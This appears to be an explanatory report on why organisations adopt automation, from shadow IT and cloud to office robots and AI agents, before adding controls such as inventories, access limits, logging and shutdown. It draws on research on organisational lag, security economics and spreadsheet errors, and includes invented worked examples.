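# Why organisations adopt risky automation faster than controls: evidence from shadow IT, cloud, software subscriptions, office robots and AI agents

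## What does it mean for adoption to run ahead of controls?

Organisations often start using a new technology before they can list every copy of it, limit what it reaches, monitor what it does or switch it off. These controls sometimes arrive years later, and until then the organisation depends on software that nobody fully supervises. This happened when office staff began to buy and build their own computer tools, and again with cloud computing, software rented over the internet, and the scripts that vendors sell as office robots. It is now happening with AI agents, software in which a language model chooses a series of actions and carries them out through other programs.

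Whether adoption has run ahead of controls depends on how many systems an organisation has deployed, how many of them have the safeguards they need, and how long the rest go without them. Two careful people can reach very different figures for the same company because they use different definitions.

### Controls

A control is a rule, setting, check or person that limits what a technology may do, records what it did, or can stop it. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives eight definitions of *security control*, most of which describe safeguards that keep information secret, unaltered and available to the people who need it. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue that US federal agencies must use, distinguishes requirements from controls. A requirement is an obligation or a need for protection,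 and a control is the safeguard an organisation selects to meet it. A company can therefore have a written requirement for years without any control to meet it.

The NIST catalogue sorts controls into 20 families, but five groups based on what a control does are enough here: listing, limiting, recording, stopping and removing. For example, a company might use a script to copy invoices from an inbox into its accounts system. The company lists the script by entering its name, owner and purpose in an inventory. It limits the script's access by giving it an account that can enter invoices but cannot approve payments. It records the script's actions in a log, whether or not anyone reads it. It can stop the script if a named person has both the switch and the authority to use it. When the company no longer needs the script, it removes it by deleting the file and closing the script's account. NIST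 includes disabling accounts under account management.

Most of these controls depend on the list, since an organisation can't close an account it doesn't know about. Limits on access are a partial exception, because a product's maker can build them in for every customer, including those that have lost track of what they run.

A control can also exist and still fail. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, sets the internal control rules that federal managers follow. Its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) distinguishes faults of design, implementation and operation. The design is at fault if a necessary control is missing or would not achieve its purpose even if it worked as planned. Implementation is at fault if the organisation puts a sound design in place incorrectly. Operation is at fault if the control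 does not work as designed, or if the person in charge of it lacks the authority or the competence. With the invoice script, the company might have no log, a log that somebody forgot to switch on, or a log that goes every week to a clerk who cannot interpret it. If a questionnaire included "do you log the actions of your scripts?", the company could answer yes in the last case and perhaps in the second.

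### The control gap

The control gap is the share of deployed systems that lack a control their organisation requires or would need. If *N* systems need the control and *C* of them have it, the gap is (*N* − *C*) / *N*. It can also mean the time from when a system goes into use until it gets the control.

A hypothetical company has 100 deployed systems, all of which need listing, monitoring and review. The IT department has listed 80 of them. It collects logs from 50 of those 80, and somebody reads the logs from 20 of those 50 every week. The gap is 20% for listing, 50% for monitoring and 80% for review. A headline could give any of these three figures as the share of "uncontrolled" systems.

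The figure also depends on the denominator. The IT department does not know about the 20 unlisted systems, so it divides by 80 and calculates a monitoring gap of 37.5% and a review gap of 75%. It calculates a listing gap of zero because it counts only the systems on its list.

As a company adds systems, the percentage that nobody reviews can fall while the number rises. Suppose that over the next year the company deploys 50 more systems and starts weekly reviews for another 20, so that it reviews 40 out of 150. The gap has fallen from 80% to about 73%, but the number of unreviewed systems has risen from 80 to 110. If the systems are about equally dangerous, the number is the better guide to the chance that one of them does serious harm. Often they are not, and a single unreviewed script with access to the payroll may pose a greater risk than fifty that rename files.

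Measuring the gap as time can also mislead. A system that went live in January and had its first review in September waited eight months. But an average of such waits leaves out systems that are still waiting for a review, so it makes the company look quicker to review its systems than it is.

### The five waves

Shadow IT is technology that people use for work without the knowledge or approval of the IT department, such as a spreadsheet that runs a department's budget or a private file-sharing account. *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes it from systems that a department runs openly, in agreement with the IT department. An IT department can attach conditions to a system it knows about, but many of the methods that work for openly run systems don't work on hidden ones.

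With cloud computing, organisations rent computing power and storage from a provider instead of buying machines, and they choose many of the settings themselves. A default is the setting that applies if the customer does nothing. A misconfiguration is a setting that gives more access than intended, whether the customer chose it or left it in place. Cloud customers also hand out long-lived credentials, which are passwords or keys that keep working until someone removes them.

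With software as a service (SaaS), the customer subscribes to a finished program and uses it over the internet. An employee with an email address and a payment card can start a subscription in minutes.

Robotic process automation (RPA) uses scripts called bots, which follow fixed rules to operate existing programs as an office worker would. They copy data, fill in forms, sign in to applications and send emails. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings and purchasing for the US government, has run bots since 2018. Its Office of Inspector General identified their speed as a risk in *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024). A bot can read, write or delete data thousands of times in quick succession, so a mistake in its logic may do serious damage before anyone notices.

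Like bots, AI agents work through other programs, often with an employee's access, but nobody writes out their steps beforehand. An agent assigned to settle a supplier's complaint might read the correspondence, look up the invoice and issue a credit, or it might do something else. The company therefore learns less about what an agent will do from a list of its purposes than it would from the same list for a bot.

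The dates in the table are approximate, and the last two columns give the typical case.

| Wave | Rough dates | Who decided to adopt | Controls often missing | Who could supply them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow IT | 1980s onwards, with personal computers and spreadsheets | Individual staff and departments | Listing, and with it most of the others | The IT department, once it knew of the tool |
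| Cloud computing | 2006 onwards | Software developers and IT teams | Limits on access to stored data; removal of long-lived credentials | The customer, through its settings; the provider, through its defaults |
| SaaS | About 2000 onwards, widespread in the 2010s | Heads of department and individual staff | Listing; removal of former users' accounts | The customer's IT department; the vendor, through login and logging features |
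| RPA | Mid-2010s onwards | Finance and operations departments, often with a central automation team | Review of logs; removal of access to retired bots | The organisation itself |
| AI agents | 2023 onwards, in wide use by 2026 | Executives, developers, individual staff, and vendors that add agents to existing products | Listing; limits on access; a dependable way to stop the agent | The organisation, the agent's vendor, the developer of the language model, and the owners of the programs it works through |

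The waves overlap. A subscription that a sales team takes out on its own is both SaaS and shadow IT, and it probably runs on a rented cloud, so adding the figures for different waves together could count the same case more than once. RPA is a useful comparison for the other waves because, as the last column shows, the organisation that installed the bots usually knew about them and had the means to control them. Secrecy is therefore a poor explanation for missing controls in RPA.

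### Buying, trying and relying

A firm might count as an adopter when it signs a contract, when a team tries the product, or when its work would stop without the product. These points can be years apart, and some firms never get past the first. Howard and Rai (1993), in *Promise and problems*, mailed a survey to 2,740 US information systems departments about CASE tools, which help developers design and write software. Departments had bought the tools very widely but had rarely put them into everyday use.

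Fichman and Kemerer (1999), in *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, measured this by comparing two curves, one for the cumulative number of firms that have acquired a technology by each date and one for the cumulative number that have deployed it. They call the space between the curves the assimilation gap, and it widens when firms are slow to deploy what they buy. They found a very pronounced gap for CASE tools, and smaller but still significant ones for relational databases and for fourth-generation languages, which let programmers write at a higher level than conventional code. They argue that a large gap is more likely when a technology becomes more valuable as more firms take it up (increasing returns to adoption) and when a firm has much to learn before it can use what it has bought (a knowledge barrier). They warned that sales figures can make a technology look destined for general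 use when it is not.

Their definition covers more than the two curves. Swanson quotes them in *How Is an IT Innovation Assimilated* as saying that "any two assimilation events could be used to define an assimilation gap". The control gap is defined the same way but one step later, with deployment as the earlier curve and the arrival of a control as the later one.

Fichman and Kemerer earlier divided adoption into six stages: awareness, interest, evaluation or trial, commitment, limited deployment and general deployment. Swanson objects that these stages end where use begins. In Swanson's account, people first experiment with a new tool and pay close attention to it. As it proves itself, they turn their attention to the work and eventually take the tool for granted. This is awkward for controls, because by the time an organisation relies on a system, its users have largely stopped paying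 attention to it.

A control becomes necessary when the technology first gets access to real data or real accounts, and none of these stages exactly matches that moment. It may come well after purchase, in which case sales figures overstate the exposure because they include tools that nobody has installed yet. It may also come during a trial. A team that connects an experimental agent to its live email has deployed it as far as security is concerned, even if the company records it as a pilot. Counting only general deployment would then make the gap look too small.

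### How a gap closes

The most obvious way to close the gap is for controls to catch up. The company lists the missing systems, switches on the logs and gives somebody the time to read them. GAO's 2025 standards now require federal managers to document a process for identifying and responding to significant changes, so that they can adapt their controls quickly.

A gap also closes when the organisation retires the technology, which happens more often than histories of successful inventions suggest. Fichman (2004), in *Going Beyond the Dominant Paradigm for Information Technology Innovation Research*, observes that new technologies end up anywhere between universal adoption and total abandonment, and that researchers tend to assume an innovation is beneficial. Retirement reduces risk only if it is complete. A bot may be shut down and removed from the inventory, for example, while its account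 can still open personnel records.

An organisation can also drop the requirement, as GSA did in February 2023 when it deleted three monitoring rules that its bot programme had not followed. This closes the gap as measured against the written rules, but the systems remain as exposed as before. A rule may be pointless, and deleting it may free time for more useful work, but any reduction in risk then comes from that work. The definition of a control gap therefore includes controls that a system *would need*, even though need is a matter of judgement and a written rule is easier to check.

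### Surveys, telemetry, audits and scans

Most evidence on control gaps comes from four kinds of data, and each would give a different picture of the imaginary company with 100 systems.

Surveys are good for learning about reasons, intentions and policies, which leave few traces in computer systems, but they are much weaker for counts. The company's head of IT would report 80 systems in good faith. Klotz and colleagues report that chief information officers vastly underestimate the extent of shadow IT, so such undercounts are probably common. Staff would report more systems if they trusted the promise of anonymity. Of the 107 publications that Klotz and colleagues reviewed, 56 gathered data through case interviews, which, like surveys, can help explain why a department set up its own systems but cannot establish how many departments do. Survey figures on AI agents also depend on whether respondents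 count a pilot as use.

Telemetry is data that running systems record automatically, such as logins or network connections. It could reveal some of the 20 systems missing from the list, because a program that sends data leaves a trace whether or not anyone approved it. But it doesn't show people's reasons, and it covers only the places where someone has installed recording tools. Much of the published telemetry comes from security vendors and describes their own customers, who may be more careful than other companies or may have bought the product because they were already in trouble. Vendors also have an interest in reporting large numbers, although they often hold data that nobody else has.

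Auditors inspect documents, settings and logs themselves and compare them with a requirement, so an audit is the best of the four for telling a control that works from one that exists only on paper. But audits cover little ground. The GSA auditors chose 20 of the agency's 119 active bots by judgement, examined the security plans of the 16 systems those bots used, and said the results could not be projected to all 21 systems that bots used. They analysed the access records of all 24 retired bots, so those findings describe the whole group. Audits are also slow. The GSA report came out in August 2024, but its count of 119 bots dates from December 2022.

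Customers of an outside service often rely on an audit of the provider. GAO describes one common type, the SOC 1 report, which can give customers reasonable assurance that the provider designed the controls in the report suitably and that they worked. Customers remain responsible for the processes involved, and a clean report on the provider isn't evidence that they have chosen their own settings well.

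In an internet scan, a researcher sends requests to a large range of public addresses and records which ones respond, and sometimes whether they give out data without a password. The researcher needs no cooperation from the owners and can repeat the scan each month to follow a trend. The results don't always show who owns a system, or whether a file is public because of a careless setting or because somebody meant to publish it. A scan also finds only what is exposed to the internet. If five of the company's 100 systems are exposed, it will find at most five, and it will miss an agent that works entirely inside the company's email.

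## Why would a sensible organisation deploy first and add controls later?

A manager who deploys a new technology before anyone can supervise it may be making a reasonable choice for the department, and sometimes for the whole organisation. Some researchers treat the delay in adding controls as a phase that organisations grow out of. Others trace it to who pays for accidents, what a firm can learn by waiting, what its rivals are doing, or which kinds of work earn promotion. If the delay is a phase, controls will arrive with experience, but if it comes from incentives, it will probably last as long as they do.

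### Organisational lag

According to the organisational lag model, organisations adopt technical innovations faster than administrative ones (changes in how they organise and manage people). *Organizational Innovation and Performance* (Damanpour and Evan, 1984) tested the model on 85 public libraries. The libraries adopted technical innovations faster, and the lag was greater in those that performed worse. Technical and administrative adoption were also more closely correlated in the better performers.

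The data seem to come from a questionnaire that Damanpour mailed to 158 public libraries in six north-eastern US states for *Technical Versus Administrative Rates of Organizational Innovation* (1983). Each library served at least 50,000 people. Just over half returned usable answers about the innovations they had introduced between 1970 and 1982, so some answers relied on memories or records more than a decade old. The lag was greater in larger libraries. Innovation had no significant effect on a measure of efficiency.

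These results link lag to poor performance but don't show that one causes the other. A well-run library with a secure budget might find it easier to manage both kinds of change. The comparison also depends on what was on offer, since libraries would adopt more technical innovations if suppliers promoted more of them. Administrative innovations are also a broader category than controls, and would include a new staff rota, which doesn't limit what a machine can do.

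Damanpour and Evan found that administrative innovations tended to trigger technical ones more readily than the reverse. Damanpour, Szabat and Evan (1989) reached a similar result in *The Relationship Between Types of Innovation and Organizational Performance*, which followed 85 public libraries over consecutive periods, though these were probably the same libraries as in the first study. If other organisations behave the same way, a firm that installs a system and waits for better management to follow is relying on the weaker of the two effects.

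### Nolan's stages

Richard Nolan, who studied how companies managed their computers in the 1970s, gave a more hopeful account. In his 1973 version, organisations go through four stages. During *initiation* they use computers for a few basic needs and plan little. During *contagion* top managers are enthusiastic, use spreads quickly, and costs rise until they cause a crisis. In the *control* stage managers respond by centralising computing, setting standards for programming and documentation, and charging departments for what they use. They often overdo the controls, and in the *integration* stage they relax them enough to get value from computers without runaway costs.

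In *Evolution and organizational information systems*, King and Kraemer (1984) examined each version of Nolan's model and found its foundations weak. Nolan started with three firms whose computing budgets seemed to follow an S-shaped curve, and used the curve's turning points as the boundaries between stages. King and Kraemer doubted that a firm's computing budget could represent its environment, its management practices and everything it had learned about computers. The model's main prediction, that costs would level off in the last stage, also failed, because costs were still climbing fast by 1979. Nolan attributed this to new technology and new knowledge, and extended the model to six stages. King and Kraemer objected that this changed the premises to suit the conclusion.

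Other researchers had trouble finding the stages. Lucas and Sutton, whose 1977 study King and Kraemer cite, found that computing expenditure in Californian local governments tended to grow in a straight line. In 1981 Goldstein and McCririk looked at 273 organisations and could not confirm the model's prediction that mature computing departments managed their data more formally. King and Kraemer had studied 56 cities in ten countries and found that those with the most "mature" policies for managing computers also had the most severe computing problems. That doesn't prove the policies were harmful, because cities in trouble may have adopted them as a remedy, and King and Kraemer thought most computing policies were reactions to problems. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that mature management brings computing under control.

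*A critique of the stage hypothesis* (Benbasat and colleagues, 1984) reviewed seven empirical studies from the previous six years and concluded that together they cast considerable doubt on the model. Parts of the description may still be sound. *An Empirical Assessment of the Stages of DP Growth* (Drury, 1983) could not validate the full set of benchmarks for each stage, but found that individual benchmarks were related to various management issues. Practitioners also kept using the model, and *Analysing Stages of IT Development* (Watkins) lists several later authors who built their own stage models on it.

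Even if the stages were real, they would offer limited reassurance about safety. Nolan's managers imposed controls because of a cost crisis they could see in the budget. An account that nobody closed, or a log that nobody reads, may cost almost nothing until something goes wrong, so a firm could cut its spending in a cost crisis without fixing either. King and Kraemer also complained that the model describes the direction and destination of change without properly explaining the mechanism. Forecasting whether a firm will add a particular control requires knowing who would pay for it and what they would gain.

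### Who bears the loss

A firm has less reason to prevent an accident if other people pay for most of it. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) illustrates this with fraud at cash machines. When a customer in the United States disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually had epidemics of fraud. US banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, though other differences between the countries may have contributed.

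Anderson also borrows an example from the economist Hal Varian, in which computer users might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves but would hardly spend $1 to stop criminals from using their machines to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Gordon (2007) made the same point about companies in *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*, testimony to a committee of the US Congress. A firm pays the whole cost of its security but gets only part of the benefit. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) interviewed senior executives for *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* and found that firms gave little or no weight to losses that would fall on others.

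The benefits and harms of a new tool can also fall on different departments within an organisation. If a sales department connects a tool to the customer database, it gets the credit for the extra sales, while the IT and legal departments deal with any data leak. Staff have other motives for bypassing the IT department, but this incentive would remain even if every purchase went through IT.

Software makers face a similar choice, which affects what their customers can buy. Anderson argues that a product such as an operating system becomes more valuable as more people use it, so a maker that arrives early can win most of the market. The maker also has to attract developers to write programs for the product, and strict security makes their work harder. In such a market it is rational to ship a product now and fix it over the next few versions. Customers then have to add controls the maker left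 out. A law can shift the loss back to whoever could have prevented it, as the US rule on disputed withdrawals did.

Split costs are probably not the whole explanation. Gordon and colleagues think that firms spend too little on security even to protect themselves, and point out that Target, JPMorgan Chase and Sony spent more after serious breaches. They call this a cursory look, and the increases don't necessarily show that the companies had spent too little. A company learns about its risks from a breach, so it may have been right to spend less before.

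### The option to wait

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn developed that idea in 2003 using real options theory. A real option is the opportunity, without the obligation, to make, postpone or abandon an investment. The option to postpone is worth more when the return is uncertain and the firm can't get its money back.

Gordon and colleagues retell an example in which an imaginary company is considering hiring security consultants. The consultants charge $1 million for the year or any part of it, with no refund. They will prevent losses of either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability. If the company hires them at once, it expects to save an average of $120,000 a month, or $1.44 million over the year, which leaves $440,000 after the fee. After one month, the company will learn which figure is right. If it waits and the figure is $200,000, it hires the consultants for the remaining 11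 months and comes out $1.2 million ahead. If the figure is $40,000, it doesn't hire them. The expected gain from waiting is therefore $600,000, which is $160,000 more than from hiring them immediately.

That $160,000 is the average of two equally likely results of waiting: losing a month's protection worth $200,000, or avoiding a contract on which the company would have lost $520,000. Learning the answer sooner makes waiting less attractive, which is why Gordon and colleagues recommend that firms share information about attacks. If the company could learn the right figure from its peers on the first day, it would expect to gain $700,000 without waiting.

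The reasoning is sound, but many real deployments do not meet its assumptions. The imaginary company finds out the truth after a month whatever it does, whereas a real company that keeps no record of what its new system does may learn very little in a year. The consultants' fee also stays the same, but a control often becomes harder to fit as people build more work around the system. The reasoning also assumes that the company can survive the first incident. *An Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment* (Chronopoulos, Panaousis and Grossklags, 2017) criticises the 2003 analysis for ignoring that attacks keep coming. In its model, attacks and security patches both arrive at random times, and a firm must suspend its operations to install a patch. Greater uncertainty about the cost of attacks makes the firm more willing to stop and install one, so uncertainty is not always a reason to put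 off protection.

The returns on new technology are uncertain too, so it is unclear why firms would delay controls but not the technology itself. Mason and Weeds (2003) offer a partial answer. They analyse irreversible investments that give an advantage to whoever invests first. The fear that a competitor will invest first reduces the value of waiting and may eliminate it. A firm may expect to lose customers if it launches a product six months after a competitor, but few firms would expect to lose customers because a competitor reviewed its access logs sooner.

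Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is waiting sensibly or neglecting the problem. After its 2013 breach, Target told investors it would speed up an already planned investment of about $100 million in chip cards and card readers. Gordon and colleagues treat this as a striking case of the reactive approach, but it would look the same whether managers had postponed the work after careful calculation or simply neglected it. A company that was waiting to learn should be able to say what it was measuring and what result would have made it act.

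### Copying other firms

Firms also adopt technology because others have it. Eric Abrahamson, who studied management fashions in the 1990s, argued that managers who can't judge whether a technique works often imitate organisations that seem up to date. Consultants, business schools and the business press supply them with techniques. As a result, firms can adopt ineffective techniques and abandon effective ones.

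Imitation could widen the control gap because outsiders can see a company's automation more easily than its controls. A company can read that a rival has automated its claims department, but it is much less likely to hear about the rival's access rules or the two people who check the results every morning. It may then copy the automation without the controls that made it safe.

According to Anderson's argument about networks, though, a firm can have a good reason beyond fashion to choose the software that everyone else uses, because more programs work with it and more people know how to run it. Adoption figures alone can't show how much of a wave is imitation, because a firm that follows the crowd may buy the same product in the same month as one that has made its own calculation.

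Fashion also affects safeguards. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes the rise and fall of total quality management, a set of methods for finding and removing the causes of defects. In surveys of managers, it fell from the third most common business tool in 1993 to fourteenth in 1999, although careful studies had found that companies seriously committed to it outperformed their competitors. One study found well-developed programmes at fewer than 10% of the largest US companies (the Fortune 1000). Repenning and Sterman conclude that firms tend to call a method a fad after their own attempt to use it fails.

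### Prevention without credit

Repenning and Sterman based their explanation for these failures on more than a dozen case studies in industries from chemicals to telecommunications. Staff can spend an hour on production, which gives results straight away, or on improving the process, which gives results later. If managers press for more output, people skip maintenance, training and documentation, and output goes up. Equipment takes time to wear out, so nothing bad happens during what Repenning and Sterman call a "grace period". When breakdowns do increase, staff have to spend their time on repairs, which leaves even less for maintenance. The managers seldom connect the breakdowns with pressure they applied months or years earlier, and often conclude that the workers have become lazy.

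Software controls compete for working time in much the same way. An engineer who skips the documentation to finish on time saves hours now but makes the program harder to fix later. Managers who rescue failing projects are easy to notice, and Repenning and Sterman found that most organisations rewarded last-minute rescues over the work that would have made them unnecessary. Over time, they argue, the rescuers fill the senior posts and promote people like themselves.

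Gordon's testimony describes the same difficulty in accounting terms. If security prevents a breach, nobody observes the loss, so the better the security, the less evidence there is that it was worth the money. Security also competes with projects that bring in revenue. Gordon says most executives would rather raise profits by increasing sales than by cutting costs, because the stock market rewards growth.

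The best evidence that firms pass up profitable prevention comes from plant maintenance. In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont discovered that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. A team of managers built a simulation game in which players saw the effects of skipped maintenance within hours. At the plants that had introduced the programme by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%. At 23 comparable plants without it, costs rose by an average of 7%. Staff at the plants that took part may already have been keener on maintenance, so the programme may not explain the whole difference.

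At a BP oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, a team spent two weeks and $5,000 stopping the plant from burning off butane as waste, which saved $1.5 million a year. People on the team had known about the waste and how to prevent it for eight years. The refinery was losing its own money and the team already knew the fix, so neither split costs nor a wise decision to wait can explain the delay. Repenning and Sterman attribute it to a belief among the staff that they had no time or resources for improvements and couldn't make a difference.

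Long periods without an accident can also change what people consider safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in a 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, which the design did not allow for. The shuttles came back safely, and engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In January 1986 a seal failed and seven astronauts died. In Vaughan's account, they were mostly following the organisation's procedures, and each decision looked reasonable given the one before. Similarly, a company that launches a system without a required review may, after a year without an incident, treat skipping the review as normal practice.

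### An invented example

A calculation for an invented company, with invented figures, shows how several of these causes combine. The company has a system ready to launch that will bring in $100,000 a month over the next 24 months. Each month there is a 2% chance of an incident that causes a $1 million loss. The company bears 40% of the loss, and its customers and suppliers bear the rest. A control would remove 80% of the risk but take three months to build. It costs $60,000 if it is in place at launch, plus $10,000 for every month the system has run without it.

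The expected loss is 2% of $1 million, or $20,000 a month, of which the company bears $8,000. The control would therefore save $6,400 a month for the company and $16,000 for everyone combined.

If the company delays the launch until the control is ready, it gives up three months of benefits, worth $300,000. It avoids $24,000 of its own expected losses from incidents during those months, and the $30,000 it would otherwise pay for fitting the control three months late. Launching first therefore leaves it $246,000 better off, even if it adds the control as soon as possible.

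The table shows how the case for the control changes after launch. The savings are for the rest of the 24 months.

| Months after launch | Cost of the control | Saving to the company | Saving to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $90,000 | $134,400 | $336,000 |
| 5 | $110,000 | $121,600 | $304,000 |
| 6 | $120,000 | $115,200 | $288,000 |
| 12 | $180,000 | $76,800 | $192,000 |
| 13 | $190,000 | $70,400 | $176,000 |

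By month 6 the control costs the company more than it saves, and the gap widens every month after that, so a company that considers only its own losses will never build it. The control would still save everyone combined $288,000, more than twice its cost.

A company that planned ahead would add the control at month 3 and gain $44,400. It would end up without the control only if the work slipped, which could easily happen. Each month of delay reduces the gain by $16,400. If the same engineers could spend the month bringing forward another product worth $100,000 a month, their manager would have a good reason to postpone the control in month 3, and again in months 4 and 5. After the third postponement, adding the control would no longer produce a gain.

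The company launches first because of the size of the benefit, and would do so for any benefit above $18,000 a month. Making it pay for the whole loss would not change that decision, because waiting three months would then avoid $90,000 in losses and extra costs but give up $300,000 in benefits. With full liability, however, the control would be worth building until month 12 instead of month 5.

The rising cost of the control has a similar effect. If the control always cost $60,000, the company would gain by adding it as late as month 14. How long the system lasts matters too, and organisations often keep systems for longer than they planned. If the company planned to use the system for 36 months, it would gain by adding the control until month 10. But if it planned for 24 months and then decided to keep the system for another 24, the control would by then cost $300,000 and save the company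 only $153,600, although it would save everyone combined $384,000.

The calculation also treats a 2% chance of losing $400,000 the same as a certain loss of $8,000. A small company that might not survive a $400,000 loss should be willing to pay more for the control.

Experience would probably not change the company's mind in time. Without the control, it has an 89% chance of getting through the first six months with no incident, compared with 98% if the control had been in place from the start. A clean record over that period is therefore almost no evidence of safety. A manager who began by thinking it equally likely that the monthly risk was 2% or 0.4% should, after six quiet months, still put the chance of the higher figure at about 48%.

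### When a delay is worth having

Some delay is efficient, because people often can't design a good control until they have seen how the technology is used. A rule written in advance may guard against the wrong problems or be so strict that it prevents useful work. In Nolan's description, managers who imposed strict controls after the contagion stage often failed to get the full value of their computers. By 1977 Nolan was describing a choice between "control", which makes computing efficient but limits innovation, and "slack", which allows both innovation and waste. King and Kraemer accepted these descriptions as fair but complained that they don't help a manager choose between the two.

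Better controls may also come on to the market. Chronopoulos and colleagues criticise earlier research on delaying investment because it ignores this possibility. In their model, a firm's option to invest in security is worth more when a patch is more likely to become available. A company that builds its own safeguard today could find that a supplier includes a better one in the product next year.

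But a company doesn't have to go without controls while it learns. Benaroch (2018), in *Real Options Models for Proactive Uncertainty-Reducing Mitigations and Applications in Cybersecurity Investment*, points out that managers can reduce uncertainty by deploying safeguards as well as by waiting for news. Logs, for example, show which later controls are worth buying. Herath and Herath, as summarised by Chronopoulos and colleagues, recommend investing in an intrusion detection system in stages, by installing it, assessing it and improving it as new threats appear. By the same reasoning, a firm should have a record of what a new system does and a way to stop it, even before settling the system's detailed limits.

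For the invented company, a useful delay might last roughly four months. Suppose a crude version of the control, available on launch day for $60,000, would remove only 40% of the risk. Over 24 months it would save the company $76,800, a gain of $16,800. If the company instead used its first three months of experience to build the full control, it would gain $44,400. Building the full control at month 4 would still gain $28,000, but at month 5 the gain would be $11,600, less than from launching with the crude version.

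## Why do staff adopt technology without the IT department?

Unlike the invented company, real organisations often don't know that a system exists, because office staff build and buy their own tools without telling anyone who could supervise them. *Shadow IT* (Raković, Sakal and colleagues, 2020), a review of 77 papers, reports that most of these staff mean no harm and simply want to finish their work or do it better. They most often build spreadsheets.

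### Errors in spreadsheets

A spreadsheet is a program, even if its author has never written code, because each formula is an instruction and later formulas depend on earlier ones. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) pooled six studies of spreadsheets that organisations were using. Inspectors typically spent several days on each of the 85 spreadsheets and found errors in 94% of them.

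Commercial auditing firms inspected 75 of the 85 spreadsheets. Companies probably pay for an audit when a spreadsheet is important or already worries them, so the audited ones may have been larger and more complicated than most. The six studies may also have used different definitions of an error.

In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people built spreadsheets on their own and got an average of 3.9% of cells wrong. Suppose that a final figure depends on *n* formulas, and that each has the same independent chance *e* of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. With 100 formulas, that chance is 98% at an error rate of 3.9%, and still 63% at an error rate of 1%.

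Powell, Lawson and Baker had previously found lower error rates in 50 working spreadsheets from real offices, where 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells contained errors. By the same calculation, these rates give a 55% to 84% chance of at least one error in 100 formulas. In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008), they estimated the effect of the errors in 25 spreadsheets from five organisations. Many errors did not change the numbers and others changed only unimportant parts, but some had a substantial effect on key results. Panko's 94% is therefore good evidence that errors are common, but it doesn't show how often they cost anyone money. In *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (2008), Powell, Baker and Lawson add that nobody had observed developers making errors in the field, and doubt how far laboratory results apply there.

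Professional programmers make mistakes about as often as people who build spreadsheets. Panko cites four large collections of industrial data, with rates from 1.9 to 3.7 errors per 100 lines of code. But software companies know this and have teams of three to five or more people inspect the code, because a single inspector finds only 20% to 40% of the errors. Few spreadsheets get a similar inspection. People who build them tend to be overconfident, and Panko's explanation is that they remember the errors they have fixed and have no idea how many remain. Error rates hardly fall after the first six months or so of experience.

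Checking every spreadsheet would be impractical. One study that Panko cites found 65,806 spreadsheets on the departmental servers of two organisations, averaging more than 4,000 formulas each. A single inspector working 220 days a year would need about 300 years to check them at one spreadsheet per day, which is faster than the inspections in Panko's table. An organisation has to decide which spreadsheets matter, so it needs to know what people use them for.

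### The JPMorgan loss

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported that the bank, in its own account of the loss, partly blamed a spreadsheet. It calculated the portfolio's value at risk, an estimate of how much the bank could lose over a set period in all but the worst cases.

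One step in the calculation measured how much certain rates had changed. The modeller meant to subtract the old rate from the new one and divide by their average, but the spreadsheet divided by their sum. The sum is twice the average, so every change came out at half its proper size. A rise from 100 to 110, for example, would have appeared as 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The bank's task force concluded that the error had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the value at risk.

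The error made the position look safer than it was, but it didn't create the position. The bank and a US Senate investigation also found a flawed trading strategy, improper accounting and failures of risk management, and it is unclear how much money a correct formula would have saved. This was not shadow IT in the strict sense, because the bank itself had been using the model. It discovered the mistake only after deciding to stop relying on the model for its quarterly report. An inventory would have listed the spreadsheet, but someone would still have had to check its formulas to find the error.

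### Enablers, motivators and missing barriers

Klotz and colleagues reviewed 107 publications published between 2000 and August 2018 and sorted the causes of shadow IT into three groups. Enablers make it possible for staff to get their own technology, motivators give them a reason to, and missing barriers mean nothing stops them.

Staff can bypass the IT department mainly because technology has become easier to obtain and use. An office worker can assemble an application from ready-made parts on a low-code platform, for instance, and a department can rent a web service without installing anything. Staff have also become more competent with technology, and those who grew up with computers can often find or build a tool faster than they can explain to the IT department what they want.

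Two motivators appear most often, each in 41% of the publications. The first is a poor fit between the IT department and the rest of the business. Some IT departments demanded extensive documentation even for small pilot projects, and staff stop asking after a few experiences like that. The second is a fault in the official system, such as inflexibility or incorrect data. Slow responses from the IT department appear in 21% of the publications and the hope of lower costs in 19%. A few publications describe staff who wanted to regain control over their work after the company imposed a central system.

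A less discussed reason is that staff may face no barrier. In one study, four out of nine organisations had no IT policy that covered shadow IT. Where rules exist, staff may not know them. In another study, 80% of employees who broke IT standards did not know they were doing so. A stricter ban would not affect these employees until somebody told them about it.

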